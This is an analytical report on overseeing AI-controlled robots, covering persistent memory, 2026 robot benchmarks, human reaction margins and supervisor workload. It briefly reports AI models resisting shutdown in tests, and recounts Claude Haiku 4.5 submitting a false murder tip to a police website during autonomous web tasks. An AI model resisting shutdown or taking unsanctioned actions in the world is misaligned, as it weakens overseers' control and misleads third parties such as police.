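Two robots that leave the factory with identical software start with the same weights and the same empty record. A month later, one has a record of a flat shared by two adults and the other has a record of a house with three children. Each robot's action, a, now depends on more than what it senses:

a = π(o, m; θ)

Here o is the current observation, m is the memory, θ is the weights and π is the rule that turns them into an action. Testers can try many observations before delivery, but the robot will form most of its memories afterwards. Even if m held only 20 yes-or-no facts, it could take more than a million different values. Most would make no difference to safety, but testers would have trouble knowing in advance which ones would.

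*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) gives an idea of how much memory alone can matter. In its simulated households, one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers and later falls ill again. Each illness changes where things are, so a glass usually found in the kitchen is more likely to be by the bed. The simplest robot looks for an object in the rooms where it has seen that object, starting with the most recent.

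When the first illness began, this robot's chance of choosing the right room first for objects that had changed rooms fell by 59 percentage points. When the illness returned, the chance fell by only 31 points. The researchers then replayed the simulation and removed only the robot's sightings from the ten days of the first illness, and the second drop was as large as the first. The figures are rough because they come from 14 objects in three households.

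In this case memory made the robot better, as its designers intend. But a test of the copy without those ten days of memory would have been a poor guide to how the copy with them would behave. A warehouse operator could keep its robots alike by giving them a shared record, though a wrong entry would then reach every robot.

A robot with persistent memory can also make an error weeks after its cause. Suppose that in March a parent tells a robot that the bottom kitchen drawer holds only plastic tubs and can stay open for the toddler. In May, while the robot is charging, someone moves the knives there. One afternoon in June, the robot leaves the drawer open, still relying on what it was told in March. Someone reviewing video of that afternoon would see the robot doing what it has done for months, and would find nothing wrong with its latest instruction.

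Ding and colleagues point out that when an agent forgets everything after each task, developers can judge its safety from the current instruction and the actions it is allowed to take. Those are no longer enough once old records shape what the agent does. The survey found no robot benchmark that scores whether investigators could trace a physical error to the stored belief that caused it.

After a faulty update, a company can reinstall the previous version of a robot's software, but this doesn't restore the robot's earlier memory or undo changes in the house. The old software may then run with memory written by the new version, a combination nobody has tested. Restoring the old memory as well creates a different problem, because that memory no longer matches the house. Ding and colleagues note that a software agent restarted from a saved state can repeat a payment it has already made. A care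 robot could similarly give a second dose of medicine because its restored memory doesn't include the first.

### Inspecting and erasing memory

A stored record can also make oversight easier, because people can read it, limit what goes into it and delete entries. The eMEM system keeps its whole memory in two files, which total about 220 megabytes for 100,000 observations. After the accident with the drawer, an investigator could search such files for the March instruction and check whether the robot had looked inside the drawer since. They could then delete the entry and rerun the decision in simulation to see whether the robot would still leave the drawer open, much as Wang and Srivastava did with the sightings. Testers could also load records from real homes into a test robot, which would make the test results more relevant to those homes.

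All this depends on what the record keeps. By default, eMEM can archive observations after an hour, and when it does, it discards the original text and leaves only summaries to search. Summaries can omit the fact an investigator needs. In Wang and Srivastava's main experiment, objects were moved to other rooms while someone was ill. Language models wrote 426 notes placing objects in those rooms, and none mentioned the illness. When the researchers told one system the cause, it later dropped that information in seven of eight runs.

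The raw sightings took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year, so storage space is no reason to discard them. Privacy is a better reason, since the same record shows when a resident was ill at home. Ding and colleagues describe a direct conflict between auditing and privacy. A log that nobody can alter is ideal for an auditor, but nothing can be erased from it when a resident asks.

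Erasing information is also harder than deleting one entry, because the system may have copied it into summaries and search indexes. Wang and Srivastava avoided this problem by removing each sighting as it arrived. In a small trial with software agents, Ding and colleagues found that one Mem0 setup still retrieved memories containing a deleted billing address.

The case for inspection is therefore strong for stored records if they keep the original observations and the source of each fact. It is weaker for recent observations, because engineers cannot read RoboTTT's fast weights to find out what the robot retained. They can still save the camera images and clear the memory by restarting the task.

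The argument mostly fails for lasting changes to the weights. Nobody can look up what a robot learned on a particular day, and removing the effect of one experience is difficult. Ding and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, when training happens in stages, one must track the full history of those stages to erase data as thoroughly as retraining would. People can restore a saved copy of the weights, but the robot then loses everything it has learned since the copy was made.

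Developers can avoid much of this by not letting each robot change its own weights. Instead, they can collect experience from many robots, train one new version and test it before sending it out. Jiang and colleagues did the training step in their laboratory. People took over whenever a robot made a mistake, and the team retrained RoboTTT on 100 of these corrected attempts, which raised its score on the toy car by 36%. If a company sent such a model to all its robots, testers would have one set of weights to examine, although each robot's stored record would still differ.

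## What robots can do at the end of 2026

A video of a robot folding a shirt shows only that it succeeded once. Judging whether robots will soon carry out long physical tasks also requires knowing how often they succeed, how fast they work, who chose the tasks and how often a person had to help. Few published tests cover all of this. In *PhAIL* (2026), Sergey Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on robot models and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 trials per task and that none gave a margin of error. With so few trials the margin is wide, so a robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

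### Moving objects between bins

Arkhangelskiy founded Positronic Robotics, which makes software tools for robot developers. Its Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL) is an attempt at a stricter test. A real robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another, much as a warehouse worker does when filling an order. A computer picks at random which model runs next. The person supervising doesn't know which model is running and can intervene only by triggering a safety stop. For comparison, people also operate the same arm by remote control.

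The score combines speed and failures. Let F(t) be the share of objects that reach the second bin within t seconds. The average time per object, capped at 240 seconds, is then:

R = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

An object that falls out of reach counts as the full 240 seconds, so a robot that moves nine objects in 10 seconds each and loses the tenth averages 33 seconds per object. The model's relative speed is the person's average divided by the model's.

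| Controller | Average time per object | Relative speed | Runs ended by a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The best models were about seven times slower than the person. Arkhangelskiy trained all four models on the same 13 hours of demonstrations with each model's default settings, so they might have done better with more tuning. Changing which side the camera and bin were on shifted GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points, far more than the gap between the top two models.

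PhAIL's results over time are a poor guide to the rate of progress because the measures kept changing. At the launch on 31 March, the leaderboard reported units per hour and the average time between failures or human assists, according to Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026). In April, Positronic Robotics' *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) put the best model at 5% of human throughput, with about four minutes between assists. The 13.8% in Arkhangelskiy's paper is nearly three times as high, but it comes from the same four families of model. The launch tests had two human baselines, and the paper uses only the one in which a person operated the robot by remote control. People are much slower through a robot arm than with their own hands, so the choice of baseline probably explains most of the difference.

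By November, the leaderboard was reporting reliability and tasks per minute. The best model reached 71.2% reliability, against 94.7% for a person operating the same arm, but it completed 3.08 tasks a minute against the person's 1.83. In the paper, the remote operator needed about 10 seconds per object, whereas the person in November took about 33 seconds per task. People did not become slower between spring and autumn, so a "task" in November must have been longer or harder than moving one object. The models have probably become faster relative to a remote operator, but these figures are not enough to tell by how much.

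If reliability in the November results means the share of attempts that succeed, the best model failed about once a minute and the person about once every ten minutes. A warehouse might accept the model's failure rate for wooden spoons but not for jars of honey. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, was not far behind the best model in reliability, at 64.1%, but it completed only 0.45 tasks a minute, nearly seven times slower.

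### Who chose the tasks

Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks the robot had not practised. With no demonstrations, it succeeded in 40% of attempts on average and completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. Average success rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, Docca reports. Five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data. The extra training took about half an hour on a gaming graphics card.

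Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that Nvidia picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations. This selection largely guaranteed a high score with five demonstrations, so the 95% is weak evidence of how the model would do on a task chosen at random. The selection matters less for the finding that a single demonstration closed more than half of the gap between 40% and 95%, so GR00T 2 evidently learns fast on the tasks it can learn.

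The strength of Nvidia's toy-assembly tests, by contrast, was repetition. The success rates of 97% to 98% under an AI agent's supervision came from 100 attempts at each of three toys. The same model and agent plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 99% per cable if the cables succeed or fail independently. When the agent simply marked on the camera image where to grip an object and where to put it, success at short moves rose from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. These results are good evidence that a robot can become dependable at a job its developers have prepared for.

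A humanoid running the smaller version of GR00T 2 served popcorn in all 48 trials and cleared a table in 93%. The 48 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The humanoid succeeded less than half the time at wiping up a liquid with a towel under its foot.

Success rates tend to be lower when someone other than the developer sets the tasks. WALL-OSS-1.0, a robot foundation model from the Chinese company X Square Robot, succeeded 55.1% of the time on 312 tasks chosen by evaluators. RoboChallenge, a platform that runs models on real robots, has 30 tasks that include placing objects and using tools. In January 2026 its top-ranked model, Spirit v1.5, had a success rate of 50.33% and was the only one to have passed 50%, according to People's Daily's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026).

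WALL-OSS-1.0 was tested on other people's tasks, while GR00T 2 was tested on tasks it was known to be able to learn, so their scores don't show that WALL-OSS-1.0 is a much worse model. The scores near 50% also partly reflect how people design benchmarks. Designers look for tasks of intermediate difficulty because a test that every model passes or every model fails can't be used to rank them.

Some leaderboards show only how models rank against each other, so a model can come first and still fail at most of what it tries. RoboArena, for example, has robots compete in pairs and ranks them as chess players are ranked. Jungco's *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* (2026) reports that Spirit v1.6 took first place there, ahead of an Nvidia model. itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a roboticist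 who once built a similar benchmark at Meta, points out that some leading positions rest on few trials. It also argues that robots remain fairly bad at picking things up and putting them away around a home, because researchers have turned to dexterity and specialised tasks.

### General-purpose models in control of robots

In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis put nine general-purpose AI models in charge of a simulated humanoid. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for themselves. They then faced unfamiliar room layouts and lighting.

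Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, but they did worse at handling objects. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model succeeded in lifting a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even though the researchers had told them it was fragile.

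Artificial Analysis gave old and new models the same test, so its scores measure progress more fairly than PhAIL's. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 57.5. Both are large gains between versions of the same model, but the test used a simulated washing machine, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well the models would handle a real one.

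Better control software can produce similar gains without a new model. Robocurve had GPT-6.2 Astra direct real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost about $164 each in AI processing. Robocurve then gave the model tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. With these tools, it succeeded in all ten attempts, at a cost of about $13 each and in a median of four minutes, which is still slow for this task.

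Other tests show the same division between planning and contact. In simulation, on Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, an agent built on a language model completed 86% of 3,000 attempts, while the best vision-language-action model completed 49%. But in tests Anthropic described in July 2026, language models with low-level control of a robot arm completed the full task at most 5.5% of the time. They did better when they could call on a model already trained to move the robot. The language models also failed at tasks that required a stable memory of where things were, or a long plan carried out without checking.

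### The Humanoid Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson designed the "Humanoid Olympics" to test everyday skills that people would recognise as useful. It had five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. In "slippery when wet", a robot could earn bronze for wiping a countertop, silver for cleaning peanut butter off its own fingers and gold for washing a greasy pan with a sponge.

Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges within months. Its robot also peeled an orange, but the company didn't count this because the robot's gripper needed a tool, which broke the rules.

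Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thought they were at least six years away. He had not expected a robot to do anything useful in a human space so soon, even as a demonstration. But he considered reliability and safety the main remaining obstacles, and said a lot could change if someone moved the robot to another table with different lighting.

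Physical Intelligence's own figures support his caution. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the Olympic tasks. For most tasks, the company had collected up to nine hours of task-specific data.

One of the feats was unlocking a door with a key, which Holson called extremely hard for a robot that cannot sense force. The robot took about five times as long as a person. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that it had been trained on that specific lock. The demonstration did not show that the robot could unlock an unfamiliar door, as a person can.

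Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks. For each, they looked for the best robot of any shape and assessed how fast and reliable it was and whether its skill carried over to new places and objects. Their ratings date from February 2026.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits, even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
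| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

Robots do best where small errors don't matter or where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A delivery robot can be ten centimetres off course on a pavement and still arrive, but a gripper that is ten centimetres off misses the glass. Many of the household entries were also incomplete in ways a short video may not show. Robots had loaded dishwashers, scrubbed pans and wiped counters, but no single robot had cleaned a whole kitchen. Other robots had carried a bag of rubbish, but none had taken the bag out of an indoor bin and closed it.

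Some of these ratings are out of date. The 19 successes in 20 at plugging in network cables came nine months after the ratings, as did the fitting of graphics cards by robots running code that AI agents had written. Neither result quite matches the task in the table, which is to connect several kinds of cable inside a cramped case so that the computer starts.

### The longest runs

On 14 May 2026, the Californian company Figure AI began a livestream of its humanoid robots sorting parcels. The robots had to pick up each parcel, find its barcode and place it barcode-down on a conveyor belt. The company had planned to stop after eight hours but kept going when the robots finished them without a reported failure, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. The run passed 200 hours and about 249,560 parcels, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200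 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). That is about one parcel every three seconds.

Figure says that nobody steered the robots remotely. A robot that got stuck could reset itself, and one that needed maintenance could leave and let another take its place, so the 200 hours were the work of a rotating team. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* explains that the conveyor at Figure's own site looped the same parcels back into the chute. Viewers saw the robots occasionally misjudge a grip or drop a plastic bag. The coverage gives no overall error rate, so it is hard to tell how a customer paying for correctly sorted parcels would have judged the work.

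Rivière and Denain found the strongest evidence of sustained laundry work at Dyna Robotics. One of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. In commercial use, Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients over three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Napkins and towels are flat and nearly identical, which makes them much easier to fold than a family's mixed laundry.

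Physical Intelligence tested its model at a working laundry with Weave Robotics and reported that the robot ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The other 8% comes to nearly 40 minutes in an eight-hour shift. How serious this is depends on how those minutes are spread out. One person could look after a dozen robots if each needed help in a single predictable block, but not if each needed a few seconds of attention every minute.

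Factory and cleaning robots have worked for longer, though reports give less detail about who helped them. My AI News reports that an earlier Figure robot worked ten-hour shifts for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts on welding fixtures. Loki Robotics told Rivière and Denain that its cleaning robots ran eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months. The company acknowledges that many unusual situations required teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely.

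| Robots | Length of the run | One job within it | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, sorting parcels | Over 200 hours | About 3 seconds | No remote control, says Figure |
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | 24 hours | Under 2 minutes | None |
| Physical Intelligence's model in a laundry | Not given | Not given | 8% of the time |
| Figure 02, loading parts at BMW | 10-hour shifts for 11 months | Placing one part | Not given |
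| Loki, cleaning offices and campuses | 8-hour shifts for over 6 months | Varied | Remote control in many unusual cases |

Warehouse robots are further along. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows items at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that handles 5,000 items a day would have up to 50 problems a day at 99% and five at 99.9%. Vulcan works in an area closed to people, so its record doesn't show how it would behave beside a person.

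Machines that mainly move around have the longest records of autonomous operation. Thousands of haul trucks work continuously in mines with little human oversight. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights without a pilot on Mars, where radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. These machines show that AI can act for long periods far from human help if it rarely has to handle objects.

The evidence is weakest for homes. Physical Intelligence has shown robots folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and tidying bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though often not on the first try. These demonstrations tested a skill, but they did not show how a robot would perform over a month with a family. Some videos of home robots don't make clear whether the robot was acting without human control. Rivière and Denain thought the $20,000 Neo humanoid did not appear to be autonomous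 in a video of it watering plants.

Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reported that a Figure 03, powered by a cable, walked on a treadmill for nine days in October 2026 and covered about 560 kilometres. This test of hardware endurance was meant to find mechanical faults that short demonstrations miss, and the robot only had to decide where to put its feet.

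### Long runs and long tasks

The first premise of the argument about oversight is that AI will soon carry out long physical tasks using a memory of what it has seen and done. The Figure livestream does not show this, because the robots spent its 200 hours doing 250,000 separate tasks of three seconds each. They had no need to remember the last parcel, and dropping it did not make the next one harder, so errors could not compound as they do when each step depends on the one before.

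When a task's steps depend on each other, the evidence only covers work lasting minutes. Nvidia's supervised robots assembled toys almost every time, and Physical Intelligence has announced tasks lasting more than ten minutes. On a harder task, a five-minute gear assembly, RoboTTT succeeded in two of ten attempts.

Progress within this range has been fast. When Rivière and Denain wrote in February, the best evidence on parcel sorting was an uncut one-hour video of Figure's robot at work. By late May, the company had streamed 200 hours. Later versions of GPT-6 and Claude Fable also did better on the simulated humanoid than earlier ones. Robots can now fold a towel and plug in a cable, so an inability to do these tasks is no longer a reason to dismiss the premise.

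Much less is known about open-ended work lasting days. None of these tests measured how often a robot would need help running a household for a week, clearing meals, doing laundry and coping with visitors who move things. A robot that can do each chore separately might still fail, because a week in a home produces combinations that nobody demonstrated. Rivière and Denain found that robots rarely show they can transfer a skill to new objects and places, and advise readers not to assume they can unless a test has explicitly shown it.

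## How much time a person has to intervene

A robot that fails in one attempt out of ten needs someone to step in when it fails. The second premise of the argument about oversight is that people will often be too slow to do this, because physical events continue while they react. How much time they have depends on what the robot is doing.

### The margin

To prevent harm, a person has to notice that something is wrong, judge what to do and send a command. The machine then needs time to reach a safe state. The person's margin is whatever time is left over:

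margin = time until harm − (time to notice + time to judge + time to send a command + time to reach a safe state)

The time until harm runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment the harm would happen if nobody acted. If intervening takes longer than that, even a person who does everything right will be too late.

A robot arm moving at one metre a second towards a child half a metre away will hit the child in half a second. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 129 experiments in which people took back control of an automated car, and the fastest group averaged 0.69 seconds. A person who took that long would react about 0.2 seconds after the arm hit the child. A supervisor with a thumb already on a stop button might be quicker than a driver, but the arm would still have to receive the command and stop within the same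 half-second. If the child were running towards the arm at a metre a second, there would be only a quarter of a second.

Distance leaves a person even less time to intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven US companies that operate self-driving vehicles, found average one-way delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds between a vehicle and the person assisting it remotely. Waymo's delay was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A picture has to reach the assistant and a reply has to travel back, so Waymo's staff abroad lose about half a second to the connection alone, which is all the time available in the example of the child.

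An automatic system can do better. If the arm's sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react to the child and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the margin is at least 0.2 seconds. Engineers can also slow the machine down. At a tenth of the speed, the arm would take five seconds to reach the child, which is long enough for most attentive people to intervene, but few customers would accept a robot that slow. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) lists limits on speed, force and torque among the ways to protect people who work beside robots.

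A negative margin therefore doesn't prove that the arm is dangerous, only that a human supervisor can't be what makes it safe.

### A plan that takes weeks

Suppose a school asks a robot to free up space in a storeroom. In the first week, it puts the fire extinguisher in a cupboard. In the second, it stacks boxes of paper in front of the cupboard, and in the third, it moves some old tins of paint next to the heater. The danger takes three weeks to build up, and anyone could undo each step in minutes, so people seem to have plenty of time to intervene.

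But each step looks like ordinary tidying, so nobody would recognise the first sign of trouble in week one until much later. If people take longer than three weeks to notice it, the margin is negative, as it was with the arm.

More frequent checks help, up to a point. If an inspector has a chance q of recognising the danger on each visit, and the visits are independent, the chance of missing it on all k visits is (1 − q)^k. With a 20% chance per visit, over three weeks a weekly inspector misses the danger about half the time, while one who comes every working day misses it less than 4% of the time. But real visits aren't independent. An inspector who doesn't know there is an extinguisher in the cupboard probably won't work it out on the tenth visit either, so sending someone else may be more useful.

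No published test has shown a robot carrying out a plan this long, so the problem in the storeroom example applies mainly to future systems with persistent memory.

### When stopping is dangerous

Unlike a circular saw, which is safe once it stops turning, a flying drone is safe only once it has landed. Descending from 50 metres at two metres a second takes 25 seconds, and the drone needs a clear place to land and enough battery to get there.

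Stopping a robot on the ground can also be dangerous. A humanoid uses its motors to balance, so switching it off can topple it onto the person it was helping. If a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler, freezing leaves the oil above the child, and opening the gripper could spill it on them. The robot should put the pan down, which takes at least six seconds if the nearest worktop is three metres away and the robot walks at half a metre a second.

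The right command can also change from moment to moment, which gives the supervisor more to judge. Stopping the robot is safe before it picks up the pan but unsafe a second later. A designer could make the button send the robot to the nearest safe state and leave the robot to work out what that is. The stop would then depend on the robot's software, which may be what has failed. Cutting the power avoids that problem, but the robot may drop the pan.

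Exponent recommends defining safe states in advance and having the machine switch to one when it approaches its limits. This works best when one state suits nearly every situation. Self-driving cars come fairly close, since they can usually pull over. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles typically do so if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. The senator's report objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without the assistant's help. A household robot has no single safe state like this, because the safe action depends on what it is holding and who is nearby.

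In tests, some AI models controlling robots have also resisted being shut down, although Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that unclear instructions could explain similar behaviour in models that were not controlling robots.

### How long people take to regain control

Automated cars provide the best evidence of how quickly people can step in. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant watches a video or reads. Then an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the participant has to steer or brake. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average response times from studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators.

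| Condition | Average time to take over |
|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s |
| High urgency | 2.25 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s |
| Holding a device | 3.61 s |

People respond faster when they have to, so some of the longer response times reflect a lack of urgency. The slowest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In a handful of studies, people also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alarm they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, which suggests that a flashing light on a household robot would be a poor warning.

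These times show when people first act, which may be before they understand what is going on. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, counts a takeover as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of their situation. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds.

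Drivers do badly when they have only two seconds to take over from a self-driving car. In *Emergency, Automation Off*, 30 people watched a video while a simulated car drove itself, then had to take over when it stopped doing so two, five or eight seconds before a hazard. Few of those with two seconds got past the hazard safely, while most of those with five or eight did.

Average response times are a poor basis for design, because some people take far longer than others. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times recommended by ten driving studies with the response times measured in them. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended warning allowed another 6 seconds. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers nearly 290 metres in that total time, so it has to detect a situation it can't handle from that far away. But drivers may mistake very early warnings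 for false alarms.

Supervising a robot is probably easier than taking over a car in some ways and harder in others. Pressing a stop button is simpler than steering round an obstacle, but a driver is already at the controls and knows how to drive, while the owner of a household robot may be upstairs. Attention also seems to make a large difference. Liang and colleagues calculate that takeovers reported by four car manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds, probably because many of those drivers were watching the road.

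Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, writes that remote supervisors will inevitably know less about a situation than someone in the vehicle. Giving them more to look at doesn't always help, since people in one of her experiments understood a driving scene less well when they also had a rear view. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate decisions with a headset than with a screen.

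An attentive person has a good chance of preventing harm that takes ten seconds to unfold, but almost no chance if it takes half a second. Between those times, the chance depends largely on whether the robot gives a warning and how clear the warning is.

### One supervisor and many robots

Companies buy robots to save labour, so they will want each supervisor to look after as many as possible. If N robots each ask for help r times an hour, and each request takes s hours to deal with, the share of the supervisor's time they use is:

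load = N × r × s

Suppose each robot asks for help every four minutes and each request takes a person 30 seconds. Four minutes is roughly the interval Positronic Robotics reported for the best model in its warehouse test in April. Eight robots would then take up all of one person's time (8 robots × 15 requests per hour × 1/120 hour per request = 1). The number of robots one person can help rises quickly as requests become rarer.

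| Each robot asks for help | Robots that fill one person's time, at 30 seconds a request |
|---|---|
| Every 4 minutes | 8 |
| Every hour | 120 |
| Every 4 hours | 480 |

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a rule proposed by Olson and Wood that the best number of robots for one person is roughly the time a robot can work alone divided by the time each interaction takes. In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight, but they expected that number to vary a lot with the task.

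Some recent robots need far less help. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learning to handle test tubes needed 42 seconds of human help in 1,365 seconds of work, and one learning to handle a disk needed 21 seconds in 2,472. At those rates, one person could in theory look after 32 robots with test tubes or 117 with disks. These limits are calculated from a single robot, though, and *Reverse to Advance* notes that an average load doesn't limit how many robots might need help at once.

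When several do, some have to wait. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait in a large fleet is approximately:

wait = s × load / (1 − load)

If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, a robot waits about 30 seconds for a supervisor who is busy half the time and two minutes for one who is busy 80% of the time. Delays occur even in small groups of robots. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a test in which one person guided four robots at once. Handling 20 scenes this way took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with up to 100 minutes when handling them one by one, but the system waited an average of 15 seconds for human input and the robots succeeded slightly less often.

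Time spent waiting for a supervisor reduces the time left to intervene. A robot stuck in front of a shelf can wait two minutes, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil may not be able to. The number of robots one person can safely supervise therefore depends on how urgent the most urgent requests are, as well as on the average load. Requests can also arrive together. If a faulty update makes 240 robots request help at once, and the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, the last one waits about two hours.

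Self-driving cars already work on this scale. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. But by Waymo's figures, seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time, so the average ride can't use more than about a minute and three-quarters of an assistant's time. The true average must be lower, because some assistants have to be free in case several cars get stuck at once.

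The assistants don't continuously watch the cars. Waymo says they answer requests from the car, which can reject their advice. The car's ability to reject advice protects against some human errors, but not all. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The arrangement also catches only the problems the robot recognises. A robot that doesn't detect a loose screw won't ask anyone to tighten it. If requests fall by half after an update, the robots may be making fewer mistakes, or they may be missing more of them. A company can conclude from a light load that its supervisors have time to spare, but not that its robots are safe.

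As requests become rarer, people also get less practice. In the driving experiments, people took control a full second faster the second time than the first. A supervisor with 480 robots would still answer about 120 requests an hour, so routine problems would stay familiar. But if only one request in 100,000 involved a fire, the supervisor would deal with one about once every five months. The owner of a single household robot might go a year without having to stop it, and would then have almost no practice at doing so. Regular drills could help, as they do for airline pilots, but few families seem likely to hold them.

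### Whether software is easier to stop

Some of these problems are no worse for robots than for software, and some are less serious. An AI agent can delete thousands of files before a robot has crossed the room. The Figure 03 in October's treadmill test averaged about 2.6 kilometres an hour, slower than most people walk. People can see robots, count how many are in a building and lock the door, whereas copies of a program can run on servers its owner has never seen. A battery-powered robot also has to recharge, so whoever controls the charger can stop it by the end of the day.

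This objection is strong for slow harms. In the storeroom, the robot worked slowly enough to give people three weeks to act, and everything it did was in plain view. The objection is much weaker for the arm and the child, because a parent could be watching the arm and still react too late, and limited battery life would make no difference in half a second. Even with slow harms, the need to charge helps less if the robot can plug itself in or hand the job to another robot.

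Software can also go wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had been in the police department's records all that time, marked as spam.

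Detection can therefore be slow even when an AI has no body. If a robot had walked into a police station and told the same story, someone would probably have noticed within minutes. In this respect, the sceptics are right that physical action can be easier to oversee.

Anthropic could have prevented the false tip by making the model wait for a person's approval before it submitted any form. The approval could have taken a minute or a week without harming anyone. A household robot can also wait for approval before it starts to move a pan of hot oil. But if a child runs underneath while the robot is carrying the pan, waiting for approval is itself dangerous.

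## Testing, undoing and reading a physical plan

People who can't react fast enough to stop a robot have to rely on testing it and reading its plan beforehand, and on repairing any damage afterward. The argument's third premise is that these methods are less dependable in the physical world than in software.

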